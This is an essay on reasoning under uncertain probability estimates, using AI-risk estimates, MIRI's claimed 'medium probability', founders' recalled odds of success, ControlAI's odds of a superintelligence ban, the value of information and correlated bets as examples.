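Some critics accept that estimates of AI risk aren't tiny but still call it Pascalian to act on them. They object to changing laws or careers because of a number that comes from argument alone, with no track record. On this usage, a 5% chance is Pascalian if it could easily be 0.05%, but a one-in-a-trillion chance of an asteroid impact isn't if astronomers have calculated it from good data. These critics want a robust estimate, and Carlsmith himself said his 5% wasn't robust.

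David Thorstad defends part of this view in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025). Many arguments for protecting the far future assume a "time of perils", in which the risk of extinction is high now but will soon fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 or more and stay low for a million years or longer. Thorstad objects when defenders of this hypothesis say that even a 1% chance of it would be enough, instead of arguing for it. He argues that anyone can invent a scenario with high stakes, such as a future dictator named Carol who tortures everyone, which he also wouldn't give a 1% chance. Since most detailed stories about the distant future exclude one another, most must have tiny probabilities, and giving one a higher probability requires evidence.

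He adds that repeating the move makes the overall probability shrink quickly. If an argument needs five claims and each gets 1%, given the ones before it, the whole argument has a probability of one in ten billion.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whom Thorstad had criticised, replied that the 1% was only an illustration. He had been criticising Thorstad for treating the time of perils hypothesis as irrelevant because it was "inconclusive" or "probably false", when a claim can be both and still determine which option has the highest expected value. Chappell also considers the hypothesis far more credible than the dictator. He is right about how expected value works, but his argument doesn't establish whether the probability is 1% or one in a billion.

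The demand for evidence has a serious drawback if it becomes a rule of ignoring fragile estimates. Suppose the risk from a new technology could be anywhere between 0% and 20%, with 5% as the best guess. Ignoring the estimate means acting as if the risk were 0%, the most optimistic figure in the range. New technologies have no accident record, so the rule would systematically favour them over familiar dangers. A company could also prevent a danger from being considered by not studying it.

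*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers also had no large statistical trials to cite. Risk managers often have to use contested figures drawn from expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. The comparison is limited because the engineers had tests and damaged parts from earlier flights, but it shows that a decision can't always wait for a robust estimate.

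Karnofsky has proposed a compromise called cluster thinking, which readers of *The best cause will disappoint you* discussed. It means looking at a decision from several perspectives and limiting the influence of any shaky one. A weak argument that one cause is 100,000 times as good as another then counts no more than a weak argument that it is ten times as good. Karnofsky points out that successful forecasters combine several models. One reader objected that the forecasters combine predictions, and that anyone who averaged the models and then maximised expected value would still let the most extreme one dominate. The limit on influence is therefore an extra rule that needs its own defence, as a ceiling on value does.

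### What better information is worth

Someone who values every pound equally and has to decide today would make the same choice whether their estimate of 5.5% is fragile or robust. If the decision can wait, a fragile estimate may be worth investigating first.

The precaution in the earlier example costs £1 million and halves the chance of a £100 million loss. Suppose the baseline risk is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, an average of 5.5%. Buying the precaution now prevents an average loss of 5.5% × 0.5 × £100 million = £2.75 million, a net gain of £1.75 million. Someone who could learn the true risk first would buy only if it were 10%, gaining £4 million half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of £2 million. The information is therefore worth £0.25 million, because half the time it prevents a purchase that would lose £0.5 million.

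The value changes with how likely the higher figure is.

| Chance that the risk is 10%, not 1% | Average risk | Best choice without more information | Value of learning the true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09% | Don't buy | £0.04m |
| 10% | 1.9% | Don't buy | £0.40m |
| 50% | 5.5% | Buy | £0.25m |
| 90% | 9.1% | Buy | £0.05m |

Information is most valuable when the average risk is close to the 2% break-even probability, where a mistake is most likely. If the two possibilities were 3% and 10%, learning which was right would have no value, because the precaution is worth taking either way.

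This partly answers Karnofsky's complaint that taking estimates literally gives nobody a reason to investigate them. The complaint holds for someone who treats 5.5% as fixed, but someone who keeps track of the possibilities behind that average can work out what an investigation is worth.

Studies are rarely certain, and an unreliable one can be worth nothing. In the earlier case, where 1% and 10% are equally likely, a study might identify the right figure 80% of the time. If it reports 1%, there is still a 20% chance that the risk is 10%, so the average is 2.8% and the precaution is still worth buying. Neither result would change the decision, so the study is not worth paying for. A study that was right 95% of the time would be worth about £0.14 million. For AI, the answer to even the best question that the worried and sceptical forecasters found would probably have changed their estimates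 only slightly.

Waiting for an answer also has a cost. If the delay reduced the precaution's protection by a tenth, a buyer who learned that the risk was 10% would gain £3.5 million instead of £4 million. The average gain from waiting would then be £1.75 million, the same as from acting at once.

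## What does it mean when an organisation gives itself a 10% chance of success?

In 2017 Elon Musk showed a documentary about AI to the staff of Neuralink, his company for connecting brains to computers, and told them there was maybe "a five to 10 percent chance of success". He meant the chance of making AI safe, not Neuralink's prospects. The Independent's *AI is highly likely to destroy humans, Elon Musk warns* took this to mean that people have a very small chance of being safe from AI, while Futurism's *Elon Musk Claims We Only Have a 10 Percent Chance of Making AI Safe* applied the odds to efforts to make AI safe.

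Those are different claims, because every effort could fail and AI could still turn out fairly harmless. Musk has more recently put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, far below the 90% or more that The Independent's reading implies. He may have changed his mind, or he may never have meant that failure would kill everyone. Neuralink has implanted its device in a human brain for the first time, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, but that doesn't tell us whether AI will be safe.

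### Four meanings of success

When an organisation works to prevent a catastrophe, "success" can mean that it survives, that it meets its technical goal, that the catastrophe doesn't happen, or that its work prevents the catastrophe. For example, a hypothetical laboratory is looking for a way to control powerful AI systems and has a 10% chance of finding one. If it does, AI developers have a 50% chance of using the method, and using it would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5%.

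| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| The laboratory still exists in ten years | 60% |
| It finds a method | 10% |
| No catastrophe happens | 90.25% |
| No catastrophe happens, because of the laboratory | 0.25% |

The last figure, the difference the laboratory makes, is 10% × 50% × 5 percentage points, or 0.25 percentage points. A donor who takes "10%" to mean this difference overestimates the laboratory's effect by a factor of 40. If the baseline risk is only 10%, a laboratory with a 10% chance of being the reason humanity survives would have to eliminate the entire risk by itself.

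The last claim is also the hardest to check afterwards. *Tumblr on MIRI* (2014), a blog post about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tries to credit MIRI with influence over Google's AI ethics board. Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, two of the people pressing Google on the subject, were among MIRI's largest donors. But the post acknowledges that they might have pushed for the same board if they had never heard of MIRI.

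### What founders remember saying

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, estimated the chance of a fairly precise event: his parents losing their whole investment of a few hundred thousand dollars. In the Academy of Achievement interview *Jeffrey P. Bezos*, he recalls telling them the chance was 70%. The other 30% covered everything from getting a little money back to becoming billionaires, as his parents did. He reckoned that only about 10% of start-ups succeed at all, so he was giving himself three times the usual chance.

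Bezos then needed a million dollars from outsiders. Fortune (2025) reports that he held about 60 meetings and that 40 investors refused. He told them about the 70% chance of failure too, and he now thinks this was perhaps naive. He also suspects that even a 30% chance of success was too generous, according to Fortune (2026).

Musk has given odds of roughly 10% to several different events. In Stanford eCorner's *Overcoming Setbacks and Saving Tesla* (2015), he says he thought success was "maybe 10% likely" when he started SpaceX and Tesla. International Business Times' *SpaceX CEO Elon Musk* quotes him giving SpaceX a 10% chance of reaching orbit. When SpaceX listed on the Nasdaq in June 2026, he said he had given it less than a 10% chance of succeeding at all, according to the interview site's page *Elon Musk* (2026). A rocket company can reach orbit and then go bankrupt, so a 10% chance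 of orbit implies a lower chance of lasting success.

Torque News quotes another version, in which Musk saw a 90% chance that both SpaceX and Tesla would be worth nothing. If each company had a 10% chance of success and the outcomes were independent, the chance that both would fail was 81%. It would be 90% only if they were certain to succeed or fail together. Musk may have meant 90% for each, but the two companies' prospects were closely linked in 2008. SpaceX had lost its first three rockets and had money for only one more launch, which succeeded. Tesla's financing had collapsed in the recession, and Musk rescued the company with his own money on Christmas Eve, an hour before it would have been too late.

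All these founders spoke after they had succeeded, so their memories may have changed. The records also leave out founders who gave themselves a 10% chance and failed, because few people interview them.

### "0%. Not 1%."

In an email on 26 December 2018, ten months after leaving OpenAI, which he had helped to found, Musk put the probability of it "being relevant to DeepMind/Google" at "0%. Not 1%", unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. He said it needed billions of dollars a year immediately. He wrote this before anyone knew the outcome. The wording is Musk's, but OpenAI (2024) published the email during his lawsuit against it, so it had reasons to choose this one.

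The following March, OpenAI announced a new company with capped profits for investors, and it went on to raise billions. It is now one of Google's main rivals in AI. Musk was describing an OpenAI without that money, so its success doesn't make his estimate wrong, and nobody will find out how it would have done without the money.

The condition is easily left out. In an earlier post, OpenAI (2024) recounts that when Musk left, he said its probability of success was 0, but it doesn't specify what would have counted as success. A probability of exactly zero is also odd, since no evidence could raise it. Musk ended the email by saying he hoped he was wrong, which suggests that he meant "hopeless" rather than literally zero.

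His 2017 and 2018 statements don't conflict. OpenAI could have become irrelevant while other people made AI safe, or caught up with Google without making AI any safer.

### MIRI's "medium probability"

MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, spent years trying to work out the mathematics of friendly AI. In May 2012 Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* why GiveWell would not recommend MIRI. He doubted that its theory would make AI safer. He thought it had neglected the possibility of AI that works as a tool and pursues no goals of its own, and he saw little in its record to suggest that its staff were unusually capable. He also rejected the argument that even a small chance of success would justify a donation.

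Yudkowsky rejected that argument too, but said that MIRI had a medium probability of success. Hurford (2013), in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, asked what this estimate was based on and what success meant. Yudkowsky answered that success most obviously meant building a friendly AI, though he would also be content if MIRI closed and others later used its work. He was optimistic because hardly anyone else was working on the problem, and he saw no reason to expect it to be especially hard just because it was important.

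One reader, Furcas, replied that progress and success are different things. Developers of unsafe AI had an easier task, so MIRI could get 80% of the way and still lose the race. Furcas was willing to say that if humanity did reach a good future, there was more than a 10% chance, and maybe a 50% chance, that MIRI would have been valuable. But these estimates apply only if humanity reaches that future. Someone who gives humanity only a 10% chance of getting there should put the chance that it does and that MIRI was valuable at 5% at most.

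Carl Shulman, then a research fellow at MIRI, thought even this gave the institute too much credit. He expected many others to work on the problem as powerful AI came closer, helped by moderately capable AI systems. He believed MIRI had reduced the risk of catastrophe, but by less than 10 percentage points. He still thought it worth funding, because a 10-point reduction would be worth trillions of dollars, and governments had spent over $100 million on asteroids with far less chance of making a difference.

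Shulman also pressed for a number, because MIRI was asking for other people's money and donors needed an estimate to compare it with their alternatives. Yudkowsky disagreed in Hurford's discussion. He said he had no idea how to estimate such a probability, and that donors could ask whether any other project had a better chance of producing a good outcome. That may be enough for a donor choosing between two projects with the same aim, but one choosing between MIRI and bednets has to know roughly how much MIRI would lower the risk. Another participant argued that the research might also speed up the arrival of dangerous AI, in which case a small chance of success wouldn't justify it even for someone willing to multiply small probabilities by large stakes.

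Karnofsky later became more worried about AI, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy, the foundation he then ran, granted MIRI $3.75 million. MIRI became gloomier, and in late 2020 it reported that its main line of research had largely failed. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, which was partly an April Fools' joke but reflected his real pessimism. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the problem and should aim to die with more dignity, which he measured by the logarithm of the odds of survival.

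On that scale, every doubling of the odds adds the same amount of dignity. Raising them from 1:10 to 2:10 increases the chance of survival by 7.6 percentage points, while raising them from 1:1,000 to 2:1,000 increases it by only 0.1 points. The measure may help people keep working when the odds look terrible, but a donor who used it to compare projects would rate these two improvements equally, even though the first saves 76 times as many lives on average.

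Nobody has built a friendly AI in Yudkowsky's sense, and AI hasn't killed everyone either. The argument over "medium" remains unsettled.

### A 10% chance of a ban

The campaign group ControlAI wants an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (2026), its leaders Miotti, Amadori and Alfour gave the group about a 10% chance of winning a ban with $50 million a year and about 30% with $500 million.

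This is more informative than "medium", because it names the event and the budget. A footnote says that the probabilities come mostly from gut feeling, and lists six barriers:

1. ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while growing very fast.
2. Its estimates of what money can buy, such as the number of advertising views per dollar, hold up.
3. It proves its methods at this scale and can keep raising money.
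4. The issue becomes one of the ten most prominent in the United States and two or three other major countries.
5. Governments that support a ban understand the danger well enough to act effectively.
6. The major powers join and enforce the ban, or the countries that do join can deter the rest.

For six barriers to give a 10% chance of success, the chance of passing each one, if the earlier ones have been passed, has to average about 68%. At 50% each, the total would be 1.6%. For the 30% estimate, the average has to be 82%, so the extra $450 million a year would have to improve the odds at nearly every step. Money can clearly help with advertising, but it is harder to see how it would persuade China.

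One of the three leaders later explained that he first estimated each barrier. He then worried that multiplying so many probabilities would make the total too low, as with Carlsmith's six steps, so he relied on intuition instead. The exercise had already made him less optimistic. Two of the leaders had guessed separately and reached similar figures, which is some reassurance, but colleagues who share a strategy probably miss the same flaws in it.

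A reader asked whether ControlAI had any record of accurate forecasts. Another thought the question unfair because forecasting and running a charity are different skills. The first replied that the record could be modest, such as a few years of annual reports in which the charity had correctly predicted its own costs and results.

ControlAI has results for the early steps. Miotti and colleagues report that over 110 British lawmakers support its campaign, including about half of those it briefed, and that its staff have met 18 members of the US Congress. These results show that it can win attention cheaply, but they are much weaker evidence that it can overcome the sixth barrier. The estimate also comes with no date more precise than "the next few years" and no figure for the chance of a ban without ControlAI. If that chance is 5%, the $50 million raises the chance of a ban by 5 percentage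 points, not 10.

### Why one outcome settles so little

Even if MIRI succeeded, its critics couldn't work out how likely that had been, because one success is compatible with a chance of 1%, 10% or 90%. Yudkowsky was therefore wrong to tell them in 2013 that they could.

Suppose a founder gives a company a 10% chance of success, a sceptic gives it 1% and an optimist gives it 50%. If the company fails, that barely favours the sceptic's estimate over the founder's, just as survival barely favours a 1% forecast of extinction over a 10% one. If it succeeds, that favours the founder's estimate over the sceptic's by a likelihood ratio of 10 to 1, but it also favours the optimist's over the founder's by 5 to 1, so success is some evidence that the founder's estimate was too low.

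Even a success gives no evidence about a founder's odds if we hear only from winners. If 1,000 founders each have a 10% chance of success and another 1,000 each have a 1% chance, about 100 of the first group and 10 of the second will succeed. A journalist who interviews only successful founders can't work out their original odds from the fact that they all succeeded. To test founders' estimates, somebody would have to record them all at the start and then count the failures as well as the successes.

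### Paying for rare successes

A funder doesn't need any particular project to succeed, because a few enormous successes could make up for many failures. Karnofsky made this case in *Hits-based Giving* (2016), an essay for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He wrote that the foundation was open to supporting work that was more than 90% likely to fail, if the expected value was high enough. His examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the research that led to the contraceptive pill. Shulman had made a similar point about MIRI, noting that most laboratories working on a malaria vaccine will never invent one but are still worth funding. This is consistent with Karnofsky's criticism of MIRI, because he had never objected to long odds as such.

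The formula that turns a yearly risk into a risk over many years also gives the chance that at least one of several independent projects succeeds. Seven such projects, each with a 10% chance, have a 52% chance of producing at least one success, and 22 have a 90% chance. But projects often fail for the same reason. Suppose they all depend on one assumption, such as that rival governments can reach an agreement, and there is a 50% chance that it is false. If each project has a 20% chance of success when the assumption is true and no chance when it is false, each still has a 10% chance overall.

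| Number of bets | Independent | One shared assumption | All succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 7 | 52% | 40% | 10% |
| 22 | 90% | 49.6% | 10% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 50% | 10% |

If every project depends on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 50% chance of being true, the chance of at least one success cannot exceed 50%, however many projects the funder supports. ControlAI's sixth barrier involves a shared assumption, because every group campaigning for a global ban needs the major powers to accept one. Adding a project that could work without a treaty, such as research on controlling AI systems, would help more than adding another campaign.

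In all three columns, an average of 2.2 out of 22 bets succeed. If a foundation pays for vaccines against 22 different diseases, shared causes of failure make its results vary more but don't lower its average number of successes. Shared causes matter much more to a funder who needs one success to prevent a catastrophe, since a second success may add little and having none could be fatal.

The calculation also assumes the 10% is accurate. Applicants have an incentive to be optimistic, and the optimizer's curse applies to funders who pick the most promising ones, so the figure may be too high. If the true chance is 3%, 22 independent bets have only a 49% chance of producing at least one success.

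### Reasons to say a low number, or a high one

Stating low odds protects founders, who can say they predicted a failure and will look brave if they succeed. High odds attract money and staff. One MIRI supporter, who put the organisation's chances at about 10%, warned that low odds are bad for recruiting and morale. But claiming high odds can look arrogant. Yudkowsky disliked the subject, and complained in Hurford's discussion about demands for modesty from people who had no better plan to suggest.

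Ten per cent is a convenient estimate under these pressures because it sounds modest but is too high for anyone to reasonably call the project a Pascal's mugging. That doesn't prove this is why anyone picked it, but it is a good reason to ask why the estimate wasn't 3%.

People can also use odds to support a proposal. In early 2018 Musk wanted OpenAI to become part of Tesla. He told OpenAI's leaders that it was otherwise on "a path of certain failure" compared with Google, but that with Tesla's money it had a small chance of being a counterweight to Google. ControlAI's two estimates similarly give a donor a reason to give the full amount, whether that is $50 million or $500 million. Musk and ControlAI may have sincerely believed their odds, but those odds also favoured what they were asking for.

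People sometimes disagree about whose interests an estimate serves. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, said that the odds of human extinction within a decade were over 10%. He added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people took this for either a terrible communications blunder or calculated fear marketing. The first explanation assumes that the statement hurt Anthropic and the second that it helped, but neither bears on whether the figure is right. Hubinger was also estimating the baseline risk of extinction, not Anthropic's chance of success.

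People's actions are better evidence that they believe the odds they state. Bezos repeated his warning of a 70% chance of failure to investors he badly needed. Musk wrote in 2016 that he had thought the chances so low that at first he wanted to risk only his own money, and he put about $100 million into SpaceX. Bezos also found low odds useful, because expecting to fail relieved him of self-doubt, and he spent the early money on removing the biggest risks one at a time. This suggests that both men believed their estimates, though it doesn't show that the estimates were accurate.

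### A model statement

An organisation can make a gut estimate useful by naming an event that outsiders can recognise and a date by which it must happen. It should also state what the estimate assumes, how far the estimators disagreed and what would probably happen without the organisation. If it adds a prediction due within a couple of years, donors can check that in the meantime.

The statement below comes from an imaginary group campaigning for a ban on superintelligence. The group gives itself a 10% chance of success, but it expects to lower the risk of extinction by less than 0.1 percentage points.

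> We think there is a 10% chance that, by 31 December 2032, the United States, China and at least three other countries will have brought into force a treaty that bans the development of superintelligence and lets inspectors check large data centres. This assumes that we raise $50 million a year from January 2027. Three of us separately guessed 4%, 9% and 17%. If we closed tomorrow, we would put the chance at 8.5%, so we expect our work to add 1.5 percentage points. The true figure could be as high as 4 points, or below zero if our campaign provokes an arms race. We think the treaty would lower the risk of human extinction by 2100 from 10% to 6%, so on average our work would lower that risk by 0.06 percentage points, or 6 in 10,000. We also think there is a 60% chance that at least 20 members of the US Congress will publicly support such a treaty by the end of 2028. If they don't, we will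 lower our 10% estimate and tell our donors.
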